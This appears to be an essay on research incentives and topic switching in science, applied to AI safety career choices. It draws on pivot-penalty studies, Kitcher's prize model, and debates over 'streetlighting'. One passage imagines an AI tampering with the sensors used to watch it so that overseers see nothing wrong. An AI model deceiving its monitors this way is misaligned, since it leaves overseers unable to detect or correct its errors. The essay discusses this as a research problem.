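Some skills remain useful after a scientist changes topic. In *Shaping scientific careers*, Mattsson and Shibayama studied how life scientists divided their time on research topics early in their careers. Those who spent more time on preparation, such as working out a research question, went on to produce more novel work. More time producing results had the opposite effect. Both effects lasted for over ten years after the scientists changed topic. Someone who has learned to find good questions may therefore lose less by switching than someone who is mainly skilled at running a particular kind of experiment.

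### Studies that seem to disagree

Other studies of topic switching give conflicting results. In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2018), Zeng, Shen and colleagues found that scientists who frequently switched topics got fewer citations per paper at every career stage. They also published fewer papers early in their careers, but more later on.

*Become a better you* (Yu, Szymanski and Jia, 2021) found nearly the reverse among more than 14,000 physicists. Those who changed direction most were more likely to see the impact of their work rise, and it rose faster. They did not publish more or fewer papers. Jia told Physics Today, in *The impact of switching research fields*, that many earlier studies had compared different groups of scientists, whereas his team compared each physicist's later work with their own earlier work.

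This design could overstate the benefit of changing topic, because it compares some physicists with their own worst years. A physicist whose papers have been doing badly has more reason to switch and more room to improve. Some would have improved whatever they worked on, because a run of bad luck rarely lasts.

There is good evidence that success makes scientists stay on their topic. In *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (2023, since revised), Yang, Ke and colleagues studied 25,245 physicists with at least ten papers each. As in earlier work, those who switched topics more often had fewer citations per paper over their whole careers. But physicists whose past papers were highly cited were also less likely to enter a new area with their next paper. Among physicists with similar past success, the link between switching often and later citations almost disappeared. So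 the earlier finding arose at least partly because successful scientists stayed in their areas.

Yang and colleagues measured how often scientists change topic separately from how far they move. Statistics to machine learning is a short move, for example, and acoustics to lasers is a long one. With past success held constant, physicists who had switched topics more often did somewhat better in later years, while those who had moved further did worse.

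The most successful group of physicists switched topics often but stayed close to what they knew. Yang and colleagues call them conservative adventurers, and they made up only about 14% of the physicists. Their later papers got up to 19% more citations than those of physicists who moved rarely but far, and about 10% more than those of everyone else combined. The pattern also held in chemistry and biomedicine. It fits the pivot penalty, since both studies link larger moves to fewer citations.

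It is less clear whether other scientists would gain by copying the conservative adventurers. Yang and colleagues studied physicists who moved rarely but far in their first ten years and then became conservative adventurers. Their citations per paper rose by only 4.8%, but the estimated gain was 34.1% after a statistical comparison with similar physicists who had not changed their habits. The estimate calls for caution because it depends so much on this adjustment, and Yang and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

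They also note that citations tend to reward modest novelty, and that their result may not apply to work that wins major prizes. Researchers who leave a successful agenda for a much riskier one usually hope to produce something closer to prize-winning work.

Changing topic may also bring benefits that citations miss. The careers article *What's the best way to change research fields?* describes a 2025 study of 1.4 million scientists, which found that those who change topics introduce more novel ideas and combine more perspectives. Yang and colleagues discuss what may be the same study, and report that it links switching to more novel, interdisciplinary and disruptive work, but also finds possible trade-offs with traditional measures of impact. Later researchers tend to cite disruptive papers without citing the older work behind them. These findings are compatible with the pivot penalty, because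 a scientist can have more original ideas after a move and still get fewer citations.

*Knowledge Independence Breeds Disruption but Limits Recognition* (2025) examined whether the sources a paper cites also cite one another, using data on 53.8 million papers. Papers whose sources rarely cited one another were more often disruptive, and this association has grown stronger over time. Hill and colleagues found that papers marking a large pivot tend to cite combinations of journals that are rarely cited together, so some of them may be more original than their citation counts suggest, though that doesn't make them correct or useful.

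The economists Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan found that highly novel papers are often recognized late, but a delay of a few years can't be the main cause of the pivot penalty. If it were, the penalty should shrink over time, and Hill and colleagues found a similar penalty whether they counted citations over two, five or ten years. Recognition after a longer delay might still matter for the history of science, but it would hardly help a researcher whose grant runs out in two years.

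In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), the evaluator praised the data and the breadth of the finding, but was concerned about the timing of rewards and thought the study had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough. Changes in what journals prefer to publish might also explain some of the penalty. The Unjournal organises public evaluations of research, but arranged only one for this study, of an earlier working paper (Kao and Reinstein, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, 2025).

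The evaluator was also concerned that the study measured distance using journals rather than fields. Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis with 154 broad fields instead of about 40,000 journals and still found the penalty. The concern about benefits is harder to answer with these data, because a paper that brings a useful method into a new field may help many people who cite only the later, better paper that made the method easy to use.

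### Applying the results to AI safety

The pivot measure would miss many changes of agenda in AI safety, because it treats each preprint series as a single venue, and researchers on very different agendas often cite the same series and the same few machine learning conferences. For example, an interpretability researcher might have drawn 70% of past references from one preprint series and 30% from one conference. If the researcher's first paper on agent foundations drew 60% of its references from the same series, 20% from the same conference and 20% from an economics journal, the pivot size would be about 0.05. That would count as almost no change, although the researcher may have had to learn a new kind of mathematics.

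The measure can also overstate a pivot. If the same researcher used familiar interpretability tools on a model of proteins and cited mostly biology journals, the pivot would look very large.

Other changes of topic would not appear in the data, because the database covers journals, conference proceedings, books and preprints, but not LessWrong posts. Turner and Pope developed shard theory largely in forum posts. A citation study would mostly include Turner's conference papers on power-seeking and his later experiments with neural networks, with a gap for the months when he was taking the greatest intellectual risk.

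Researchers who switch topics within AI safety keep most of their contacts and reputation, so any penalty probably comes mainly from lost expertise. Moving from interpretability to evaluations resembles the small changes of topic that did well in the study by Yang and colleagues, but moving to agent foundations is a much bigger change, even if the references in the researchers' papers suggest otherwise.

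Citations also don't measure how much a paper reduces the risk from AI. Turner became critical of the power-seeking work that had brought him recognition. A theorem cited by only ten people could be more valuable than a widely cited one if one of those ten used it to design a safer system. The pivot penalty is therefore better evidence about what a researcher may lose than about whether the switch is good for the world. But the patent results suggest that work far from one's expertise is often less useful as well as less praised, which is a reason not to separate the two questions completely.

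The study does not follow people who switch topic and then persist, so a researcher considering a long agenda cannot learn from it how long the penalty lasts. Its main measure compares each paper with the author's previous three years of work. Once a researcher has published on the new topic for three years, the old topic drops out of the comparison and further papers count as small pivots. Hill and colleagues also compared each paper with everything its author had published before and still found a penalty, but this comparison also looks at single papers and does not show whether people recover. Someone who struggled for two years after switching and then did their best work would appear in the main data as the author of a few large pivots with low citations, followed by many successful papers that count as small pivots.

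## Why would a reward system that wants discoveries discourage risky work?

Sociologists, economists and philosophers disagree about how the hope of credit affects scientists' choice of problems. In some of their models, scientists who want credit choose neglected approaches, and in others they stay with safe ones. The result depends largely on whether scientists have to solve a problem to earn credit or only have to publish something about it.

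### Priority and the Matthew effect

The sociologist Robert Merton, in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), described credit as the form that property takes in science. Scientists establish a claim to a finding by giving it away, and they keep only other people's acknowledgement that it was theirs. Under the priority rule, this acknowledgement goes to whoever made the discovery first, and others working towards the same result get little or nothing, however close they were.

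Fame also affects who gets the credit. Eminent scientists get much more recognition than unknown ones for comparable contributions. Merton named this pattern in *The Matthew effect in science* (1968), after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew that promises more to those who already have. His main evidence was the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. The laureates told her that they received too much credit for joint work, and Merton believed them because they had gained from the pattern and had no grievance. He later admitted that he had relied so heavily on Zuckerman's study that she should have been his co-author.

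Merton's later essay describes two papers that the biologists Richard Lewontin and John Hubby wrote together and published back to back. Hubby was the senior author of the first, which described a method, and Lewontin of the second, which applied it. By 1985 the first had about 310 citations and the second about 525. Lewontin and Hubby attributed the gap to the Matthew effect, because the readers were population geneticists, who had known Lewontin for years. Hubby's reputation was among biochemical geneticists, and it did him little good with this audience. Readers may also have cared more about the results than the method, so one pair of papers is weak evidence. But a researcher who takes up a distant agenda could easily have the same experience as Hubby.

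The Matthew effect makes a risky agenda less harmful to the career of someone like Bengio, who can expect people to read whatever he writes next. A newcomer who solves a hard problem may see much of the credit go to a better-known colleague. It is also hard to show talent early with a slow agenda, and Merton worried that scientific institutions favour people who do, so that a small lead at the start of a career can grow into a large one.

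### How a prize can spread researchers out

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that ambition can lead people to take up risky work, although the discussion so far suggests that ambitious people should avoid it unless they are already famous.

He imagined a community of chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives any one chemist a better chance, so every chemist uses it. But only model-building could have revealed this structure, so they never find it. Although each chemist made a reasonable choice, the group should have had some members build models.

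In a neighbouring country, the chemists care only about winning a prize for the discovery. If a method succeeds, everyone who used it has an equal chance of the prize. Suppose that $n$ of the $N$ chemists use the first method, and that $p_1(n)$ is the chance that it succeeds with $n$ people working on it. The chance for the second method is $p_2$, which likewise depends on how many people use it. A chemist on the first method gains by switching if

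$$\frac{p_2(N-n+1)}{N-n+1} > \frac{p_1(n)}{n}$$

The left side is the chemist's chance of winning the prize after switching, and the right side is their chance if they stay. A crowded method can be a bad choice for an individual even when it is the most likely to work, because many people compete for the same prize.

Suppose ten researchers can choose between two agendas. Agenda A has a 0.6 chance of success as long as anyone works on it, and agenda B has a 0.1 chance. A success brings one unit of credit, which everyone on the successful agenda shares equally. If all ten work on A, each can expect 0.6 ÷ 10 = 0.06 units of credit. A researcher who switched to B would share credit with nobody and could expect 0.1 units, so at least one of them will switch.

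The nine people still on A can now expect about 0.067 each. If a second person moved to B, the two there could expect only 0.05 each, so nobody follows. The person on B would get 0.06 by going back, and therefore stays. Nine and one is the only stable split. (Kitcher's approximate formula, $p_1N/(p_1+p_2)$, gives 8.6.)

If everyone had joined the agenda more likely to succeed, all ten would have chosen A. With one person on B instead, the chance that at least one agenda succeeds rises from 60% to 64% if the outcomes are independent, or to 70% if the two can't both succeed, which Kitcher assumes to keep the algebra simple.

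Kitcher took the prize for granted, but Michael Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, asked why science should follow the priority rule, which rewards only the first to finish and seems harsh on someone a week behind. He argued that any system of scientific rewards is a way to divide researchers among research programmes for society's benefit. The priority rule does this especially well when a second success adds little to the first. For example, society gains little when a second group finds the structure of the same molecule, and giving that group full credit would encourage researchers to duplicate nearly finished work.

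On this account, a risky agenda can attract even a selfish researcher because it has less competition.

### Credit for every paper

Now suppose researchers earn one unit of credit for each paper, whether or not anyone solves the problem. Over a few years, a person on agenda A writes four papers and a person on agenda B writes one. If all ten researchers are on A, someone who moves to B earns one unit of credit instead of four.

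Under this rule, each researcher keeps the credit for their own papers, so crowding on A doesn't reduce anyone's credit. Researchers on A therefore no longer have a reason to move to B, even if B also yielded four papers.

Most researchers can earn both kinds of credit. Suppose that solving the problem is worth $P$ papers, and that all ten researchers are again on A. A researcher who moves to B gives up three papers but raises their expected share of the prize from $0.06P$ to $0.1P$. The move is worthwhile only if $0.04P$ is more than 3, so the prize has to be worth more than 75 papers. I made up the paper counts, but a small, dependable difference in output can outweigh a large prize that will probably never come.

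*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026), a paper on how AI may change research and peer review, traces the general problem to a 1991 economic theory by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. In that theory, people whose pay depends on the measurable parts of a job put less effort into the parts that nobody can measure. Exploratory research is vulnerable to this because its importance is often hard to establish before anyone understands its implications.

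AI safety seems closer to this second system. Interpretability researchers can earn credit steadily, while agent foundations researchers depend more on a success they may never have.

### What the prize model takes for granted

Kitcher assumes that any answer will be "recognizably either correct or incorrect". That is reasonable for the structure of a molecule, which other chemists can check. But the incentive to join B weakens if people might not recognise a success. In the example, the first person to join B could expect 0.1 instead of 0.06 on A. If there is less than a 60% chance that others would recognise the success in time to help that person's career, they would do better to stay on A.

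Recognition is likely to be slowest for the most original work. *Priority of discovery in the life sciences* distinguishes the disclosure of a discovery, which happens on a definite date, from its validation by other scientists, which can take any length of time. In agent foundations, validation could take very long, because a correct theory of agency might be hard to tell from a mistaken one until somebody builds a system with it, and even then the main sign of success might be that nothing went wrong.

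In another version of Kitcher's model, scientists choose between theories and want posterity to remember them as early champions of the one that wins. That hope may well motivate some people, but it doesn't give them an income in the meantime.

Scientists can also reward a false finding. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that Kitcher's and Strevens's case for the priority rule depends on strong assumptions about whether findings can be replicated. The rule discourages scientists from checking findings, because they get little credit for repeating an experiment.

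The researchers in Kitcher's model also have to know each agenda's chance of success. If all ten think that B has a 5% chance, nobody joins it, because a place on A is worth 0.06. They would all be making a mistake if the true chance were 10%. Kitcher accepts that exact probabilities are unrealistic, but thinks scientists often have a rough sense that too many people are using one method. That is plausible for two established laboratory techniques, but the estimate for a new agenda may be little better than a guess, like Turner's 5% for shard theory. The philosopher Michael Weisberg, working with Ryan Muldoon, has criticised both Kitcher's and Strevens's models. In *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg describes an alternative in which scientists start without knowing which approaches are valuable, and learn by exploring.

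Runners-up also appear to get far more credit than the priority rule implies. In an MIT economics thesis, Stein (2021) used a repository of standardised discoveries to find teams that had raced for the same result. Losing teams were only 2.5% less likely to publish, though they were 18% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal and got 20% fewer citations. The effects on their careers were modest.

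This helps researchers who lose races, but it weakens the incentive to leave a crowded agenda. Suppose the first of the ten researchers to solve A's problem gets one unit of credit and each of the others gets 0.8. A researcher on A can then expect about 0.49 units, almost five times as much as the lone researcher on B. This probably exaggerates the effect, since the tenth researcher to finish would presumably get less credit than the second. But if runners-up get most of the credit that the winner gets, a crowded agenda is much more attractive than it is in Kitcher's model.

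Both the example and the simplest version of Kitcher's model also assume that one person can give an agenda a real chance. Suppose instead that there are twenty researchers and B has no chance unless at least two people work on it. Each researcher on A can expect 0.03. A researcher who moves to B alone can expect nothing, although two who moved together could expect 0.05 each.

Kitcher saw that if an approach needs a critical mass of people, self-interest can leave a large community stuck on the popular one. He suggested that the head of a laboratory could solve this by switching and taking the graduate students along. Viola (2015) likewise argues in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that a good division of labour depends on institutions as well as individual incentives. An AI safety researcher who can bring a small team to a new agenda is therefore in a better position than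 one who has to start alone.

Kitcher knew that his prize-seekers were a caricature. *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle* lists other influences on scientists, including curiosity and outside demand for their results. Some people will work on an unpopular idea because they believe in it or are stubborn. Kitcher's examples include the geologist Alexander du Toit, who kept defending continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when physical arguments seemed to rule it out. A field with enough people like du Toit can explore risky ideas even when its rewards discourage such work, though their own careers suffer.

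### Bad luck can look like idleness

A community could encourage risk by paying people who attempt something difficult and fail, but Gross and Bergstrom (2024) explain in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* why this is hard. Evaluators usually see a researcher's results, but not how hard they worked or how risky the project was. A researcher with no results after three years may have taken a risk and been unlucky, or may have done very little work.

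Suppose a project takes 1 unit of effort, a researcher who doesn't work on it is certain to fail, and only success brings a reward. Working is then worthwhile on average only if the chance of success times the reward is at least 1. A project with a 90% chance of success needs a reward of at least 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11, while one with a 20% chance needs at least 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5.

If any success earns a reward of 2, the researcher gains 0.8 on average from the safe project, after subtracting the effort, and loses 0.6 on the risky one. A risky success would have to earn 9 to make the projects equally attractive. Rewarding failure doesn't solve the problem, because people who did no work would also receive that reward. To make the effort worthwhile, success would still have to earn at least 1.11 more than failure on the safe project and at least 5 more on the risky one.

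These figures are for researchers who care only about their average reward. Gross and Bergstrom assume, more realistically, that people dislike risking their livelihoods. In their example, a reward has to be four times as large to be worth twice as much to the researcher. Under that assumption, the safe project needs a reward of about 1.23 and the risky one 25.

Dislike of risk also weakens Kitcher's argument when researchers share the credit. In the earlier example, a researcher on A had a 60% chance of a tenth of the credit, and the first person on B would have a 10% chance of all of it. On Gross and Bergstrom's scale, staying is worth about 0.19 and moving only 0.1, so a cautious researcher stays. If one person takes all the credit, as in Kitcher's story, both choices are gambles for the same prize, and moving is still better.

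In the full model, scientists collectively decide how to reward one another. A riskier project is more likely to end with nothing publishable, but is worth more on average if it does produce a paper. In the main numerical example, science advances fastest when everyone works as hard as possible on projects that have a 50% chance of failing, which gives an average output of 0.25. But scientists would choose rewards that lead them to work less hard and pick safer projects, which lowers average output by 19%, to about 0.203.

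A central planner who cared mainly about progress could restore the higher output by rewarding major discoveries much more and minor ones less. But scientists would be worse off, because more of them would end up with little after years of honest work. So a community may accept slower progress to protect its members, which doesn't necessarily mean its institutions are badly designed.

In this model, researchers avoid risk because evaluators can't see how hard they work. If evaluators could see effort, they could give the same reward to everyone who did the agreed amount of work, whatever the result. Nobody would then have a reason to avoid risk, even if evaluators still couldn't tell which projects were risky.

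Gross and Bergstrom argue that although managers and colleagues can often see effort, academic careers depend on the judgement of a wider community that can't. This is less true of AI safety, where a mentor can tell an employer that somebody worked hard and thought well on a project that failed. Evaluators in the model lack this information, but it only helps people who, unlike rmoehn, know someone who can vouch for them.

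Gross and Bergstrom prove that rewards discourage risk when effort affects only the chance of getting a publishable result. They expect the same when effort also improves the quality of the result, and a second numerical example supports this, but they can't rule out exceptions. Their model also assumes that scientists are identical and that each attempts only one project. Real researchers can combine a risky project with safer ones and can often salvage something useful from a failure, both of which make risk easier to bear. But they also differ in ability, so an evaluator who sees a failure may question the person's talent as well as their effort.

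AI safety also has a donor, Coefficient Giving, that is large enough to act somewhat like the model's planner. It could reward rare, major successes much more generously than steady output. But it would still have to ask researchers which successes were major, and this is why Gross and Bergstrom doubt that anyone could plan science without relying on researchers. Many funders of risky research also ask applicants what they produced with earlier grants. That sends a mixed message, but Gross and Bergstrom think it may be a reasonable compromise when funders can verify only results.

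Safe work can also spread through a selection effect, in which some people or projects survive and others drop out, without anyone changing their mind. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) models a community in which the more successful laboratories' approach to risk becomes more common. If risky projects get less support and are harder to publish, laboratories that attempt them have fewer successes, and their approach becomes rarer. In the simulations, risk-taking was more likely to win out when risky successes brought larger rewards. Larger rewards therefore help whether or not scientists respond to incentives. But somebody has to identify the work that deserves them, which is hardest when its value is not yet clear.

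### Whether extra citations repay the risk

Original work could still be the better choice if it earned enough extra citations when it succeeded. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans tested this in biomedical chemistry in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013). The figures here are from that version, and the American Sociological Review published the study in 2015.

Foster and colleagues used 6,455,756 abstracts from MEDLINE, a database of medical research, each tagged with at least two chemicals. They treated the appearance of two chemicals in the same article as a claim that the two were related. They sorted articles into three kinds of project. A "repeat" project involved only relationships that earlier articles had reported. A "new" project included at least one new relationship between known chemicals, and a "jump" introduced at least one new chemical.

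Most scientists stayed close to what others had done. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the relationships in the articles were repeats, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals, and 1.8% involved a new chemical. These shares hardly changed, although the number of unexplored relationships grew from 22 to 188 times the number of known ones. Many of these were surely worthless, but Foster and colleagues still think scientists were missing opportunities.

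More original projects earned more citations. Repeat projects averaged 8.38, new projects 11.00 and jumps 12.90. But a scientist trying to maximize citations also has to consider the chance of publishing nothing. A jump matches a repeat project's citations on average only if it is at least 65% as likely to lead to a paper (8.38 ÷ 12.90 ≈ 0.65). For a new project, the threshold is 76%. If 90% of repeat projects led to a paper, for example, about 59% of jumps would have to do so.

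Foster and colleagues thought it unlikely that risky projects succeed that often, and concluded that the extra citations don't make up for the risk. This is a reasonable judgement, but they did not measure the success rate, because MEDLINE has no record of projects that never led to a paper. The calculation also leaves out time. If a jump took twice as long as a repeat project, it would have to be 1.3 times as likely to succeed to earn citations at the same rate. Accounting for time therefore makes their conclusion more plausible, at least for slow projects.

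Foster and colleagues suggest that some scientists attempt original work, even if ordinary citations don't justify the risk, because they are gambling on extraordinary success. The most cited articles contained more new relationships and new chemicals than articles in general, and so did articles by winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry. The hope of winning a prize might explain why these scientists took risks, but some may have been able to take them because they already had secure jobs and good laboratories, as the Matthew effect would predict.

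These results can be consistent with the pivot penalty, even though papers far from their authors' earlier work are especially rare among the most cited. Foster and colleagues measured whether an idea was new to the field, and a researcher can have a new idea without changing fields. Winners of the most elite prizes were unusually likely to introduce new chemicals and to find new relationships within a cluster of closely related chemicals. Foster and colleagues suggest that these new relationships get attention because an established community already cares about the chemicals. An AI safety researcher who has a risky idea within a familiar agenda may therefore have a better chance of recognition than one who takes an equally risky idea to an agenda with few readers.

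## Does AI safety reward tractable problems over important ones?

A field can fill up with low-risk work even if nobody in it prefers such work, as the simulation of competing laboratories suggested. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that this has happened in AI safety. He compared most of the field to the drunk in an old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Streetlighting means working on a problem because progress on it is easy, whether or not that progress leads to the answer researchers need.

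Wentworth took it as given that most researchers are streetlighting, and his essay is about how the field got into this state. He linked to other posts that argue for the premise, since answering every researcher's defence of their own work would have taken hundreds of pages. People who reject the premise can still use his explanation, because the pressures described in both of his models would push researchers towards easy problems even if those were the right problems to work on.

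### Alice leaves and Bob gets another grant

Wentworth imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who each get a short grant or a place on a training programme. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when people can't check. Bob works on debate, in which AIs argue against each other to help a human judge find the truth. After a few months, Alice understands much better why ELK is hard. She correctly sees that she is making no progress and moves to technical governance. Bob has some small but tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him.

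Funders can easily see that Bob is making progress, but they can hardly measure whether his work makes human survival more likely, so they reward the progress. Alice might also have stayed until she burned out or her funders noticed that she had produced nothing, and the field would still have lost someone working on the hard problem.

Small differences in how many people continue each year add up quickly. Suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and each year 80% of those on easy problems continue but only 50% of those on hard ones do. After three years, about 26 people are left on easy problems and 6 on hard ones, so about 80% of the remaining researchers work on easy problems.

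This would also be true if the hard problems were hopeless, in which case the people who left were right to leave. Alice can still contribute to AI safety, and she may do more good in governance. But unless she writes up what she learned about ELK, the next person will have to spend the same few months learning it.

Wentworth thinks AI companies select ideas in a similar way. In his example, the head of a company wants to win the race to build AGI but also needs a safety strategy, and consults two respected thinkers. One believes that alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing. The other's views, with some stretching, seem to permit racing, so the company adopts a version of them.

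A possible real case comes from *What just happened?*, a 2026 essay by an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021. John Schulman was then working on WebGPT, which let a language model browse the internet. The author recalls Schulman arguing that this counted as alignment work, roughly because a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined him, and much of the code later went into ChatGPT. The author thinks that people who want their research to matter can nearly always imagine a future in which it does, and that money and status influence which future they imagine.

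That is one person's recollection, and Schulman might describe his reasons differently. The author's evidence about their own motives is stronger. The author reread an old post about the field's reluctance to challenge AI companies and found their own strong vote against the post, probably cast for fear of alienating OpenAI.

### Carol looks away

Newcomers drift towards easy problems even before anyone has turned down their grant application, which selection doesn't explain. Wentworth's explanation is that they flinch from hard problems. Carol, another imaginary researcher, also takes up ELK. She realises that an AI could tamper with the sensors used to watch it, so that people would see nothing wrong and have no visible mistakes to learn from. She briefly wonders whether a solution could do without the sensors, but within seconds she finds she has no idea where to begin and goes back to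 something easier.

Carol may justify her choice afterwards by saying that the problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption, or that an easier version is still useful progress. She may also hope that near-term AI will solve the hard part. Most often, according to Wentworth, she doesn't think about the choice, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

Wentworth's explanation is hard to test, because any of Carol's reasons could also be true. He expects someone who loses one rationalisation to find another, so he can interpret almost any defence as more evidence of flinching. He mentions a workshop in which people tried to solve levels of a puzzle game, Baba Is You, without trial and error. He says they very often made a simplifying assumption and then claimed the level was unsolvable without it. But people may behave differently when they have years to think. Turner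 says he returned to problems with clear boundaries when a harder exercise made him uncomfortable, which is closer to what Wentworth describes.

One reader doubted that people flinch like this, because the field praises those who point out new difficulties, and Carol could have got credit for writing about the sensors. The reader has a point. Wentworth's own essay was popular, and so was Wei Dai's post on illegible problems, which LessWrong's editors featured. But a post about a difficulty earns praise once, and Carol would still have to find something to do for the next two years, with no idea how to start.

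Someone else replied that people had been more open about this five years earlier, saying that the real problems were too hard and that they needed to eat and have friends. A person who says this has looked at the harder problem and decided that they can't work on it and still meet those needs, which is different from flinching.

Wentworth proposes recruiting different people. He blames effective altruism student clubs, which he thinks recruit fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. He thinks it takes roughly the ability of a "physics postdoc" to find a way to start on the hardest problems. Most participants at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, seemed to him to have found one.

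A critic reviewing the essay for LessWrong's annual review objected that Wentworth is wrong about checkable facts, such as the technical background of people at MATS, but gave no figures. If the objection is right, it weakens Wentworth's account of who enters the field but not his selection model, since a physicist without results can also run out of money.

Another reader thought the most common failure was simply that many people, including some who are extremely good at hard problems, never ask what it would take for superintelligent AI to go well. If so, recruiting physicists might not help much, because they could easily choose a fascinating problem that has little to do with safety.

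### Whether the easy problems are the wrong ones

The critic from the annual review also argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation by tractability. A year of work is worth roughly the value of solving the problem multiplied by how much the year raises the chance of a solution. Suppose solving one problem is worth 100 units and a year of work raises the chance of solving it by 0.1 percentage points, for an expected gain of 0.1 units. If solving another problem is worth only 5 units but a year of work raises the chance by 5 percentage points, the expected gain is 0.25 units, so the less important problem is the better choice.

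Wentworth could accept this arithmetic, but he argues that Bob's results are worth almost nothing because they don't address anything likely to decide whether humanity survives. A high chance of success doesn't help if the results have almost no value. He and his critics therefore disagree mainly about the value of work such as debate and interpretability.

Part of the case he links to is *How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge*, by Nate Soares. Soares expects a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas and the methods that kept it aligned stop working. He asks whether other researchers' plans would survive this. One plan, ELK, is to train a second system to report what the AI knows. Soares compares researchers pursuing it to someone who scans animals' brains throughout evolution and learns to decode vision quite well, but then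 one species invents language and abstract mathematics. The reporting system would probably fail when people needed it most.

Soares calls his post a summary of his views, not a full argument, and warns that he may have misunderstood the people he criticises. His verdicts depend heavily on the sharp left turn, so someone who expects abilities to grow gradually, with time to correct mistakes, has much less reason to accept them. Soares thought Wentworth's own research on how minds form concepts was aimed at the real problem, but he understood that Wentworth was by then mostly working on something else.

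Many researchers would say their results are part of a larger solution. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent about a decade on what he considers the core of alignment, partly agrees. He thinks solving whatever is solvable is a reasonable way for a large group to approach a new science, and that the alignment field of 2024 would eventually succeed this way. But he expects it to take far too long, because he thinks the deadline is short and alignment needs ideas about minds that nobody has had yet. Someone who expects more time, or expects AI to do much of the research, could accept his description of the field and still advise Bob to carry on.

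Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, objected that most work in many fields is bad, partly because of bad incentives, and that a few people do good work anyway. On this view, Wentworth holds alignment to a standard that few sciences meet. The number of people doing good work probably matters more than their share of the field. But the majority influences who gets hired and funded, so a small group of theorists may find it harder to attract people as the rest of the field grows.

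The dispute may also be about taste. The annual review's critic thought most of the essay sounded like the complaint of someone who likes physics-style research and dislikes what the average alignment researcher enjoys. An organiser of ILIAD, the conference Wentworth admired, called such sweeping dismissals unfair and named debate as an example of valuable work. Wentworth uses debate as his example of an easy problem, but it may be easy to produce results about debate and still very hard to use it to make an AI safe.

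A more favourable reviewer found the idea of flinching insightful but disagreed that researchers must confront the central problem directly. The reviewer thought people with well-developed curiosity and taste can do great alignment work without trying to solve that problem. If that is right, a researcher who can't explain how their work addresses a bottleneck may still be doing something important.

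### Problems that decision-makers cannot see

Wei Dai argues that the field neglects problems its leaders can't see, which aren't necessarily the hardest ones. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, he assumes that companies and governments are unlikely to release an AI while a problem they understand remains unsolved. Solving that problem removes an obstacle to release, which leaves less time for the problems they don't understand. He concludes that work on highly legible problems could have little value or even do harm, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

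He thought of this while trying to understand why he felt bad about the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joining Anthropic. He had often said that he wanted more philosophers in alignment, but realised that he wanted them to work on illegible problems.

Several readers doubted that leaders would wait for a solution even when a problem was obvious. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Wei Dai replied that his argument still applies to any safety problem that would delay a release. His reply is logically sound, but there may be few such problems, in which case most legible work does no harm of this kind.

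Others defended the field's choices. One reader suspected that researchers neglect many problems for good reason, since some philosophical questions could wait until after people build advanced AI, as long as they can still correct it. Wei Dai himself mentions Paul Christiano's defence that aligning current models can teach researchers what they need for less legible problems later. Legibility also depends on the observer. Much ordinary alignment research deals with problems that company executives don't yet see, so the people doing it may think they are already following Wei Dai's advice.

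Wei Dai argues that once a researcher has made a problem legible, more work on it may do harm if other problems remain illegible. He thinks researchers should then change direction rather than follow their momentum. They would have to leave just as employers and funders had begun to value what they know.

In November 2025, Benson-Tilsen described the personal costs in a list of advice for people who want to work on the core of alignment. He thinks its most important problems tend to be illegible, so the people who work on them are less likely to get funding, research positions, mentors, collaborators or political influence. He said he was giving this advice without evidence, but most of these losses are to be expected if funders and employers have trouble judging the work.

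He recommends limiting the losses by doing some legible work as well, keeping a way back, and checking whether each sacrifice is necessary, because people often make ones they could have avoided. Some people will still decide that they would lose too much, and he would much rather they said so than took a loosely related job and persuaded themselves that it addressed the hard problem. This is good advice even for people who never take up an illegible problem. Someone who can admit to choosing an easier problem for the salary doesn't need Carol's excuses and can still notice a better opportunity.

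### Searching close to home

The philosopher Adrian Currie, in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, argues more generally that scientific incentives are poorly suited to research on existential risk. He distinguishes cold searches, in which scientists methodically try ideas close to what they already believe, from hot searches, in which they try distant ones. A community can search widely even when each member is cautious, if its members start from very different beliefs.

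Currie thinks modern science encourages cold searches. Scientists need their peers' approval to get grants and publish papers, and funders want to know in advance what a project will achieve. A scientist who takes a strange idea seriously can lose their reputation. Jobs are also scarce. Citing a 2017 editorial in *Nature*, he says that only three or four in every hundred British doctoral students will get a permanent university post. With odds like these, few people will hurt their chances further by attempting something radical.

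This may do no harm when a subject is well understood. But existential risks from new technology have no precedent to learn from, and they involve complicated systems that scientists can't isolate and study piece by piece. There may also be dangers that nobody has thought of. Currie concludes that the community studying existential risks has to search widely. He calls a science well adapted if its incentives promote the results people want under the conditions it faces, and he thinks existential risk research fails this test.

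Currie describes his argument as informal and his list of causes as speculative. Some of these causes are weaker in AI safety than in universities, because the field has forum posts and open training programmes. Others, such as reliance on a few funders and competition for places, are at least as strong. Researchers can now run experiments on fairly capable AI, so Currie's point about unprecedented risks applies mostly to much more powerful future systems.

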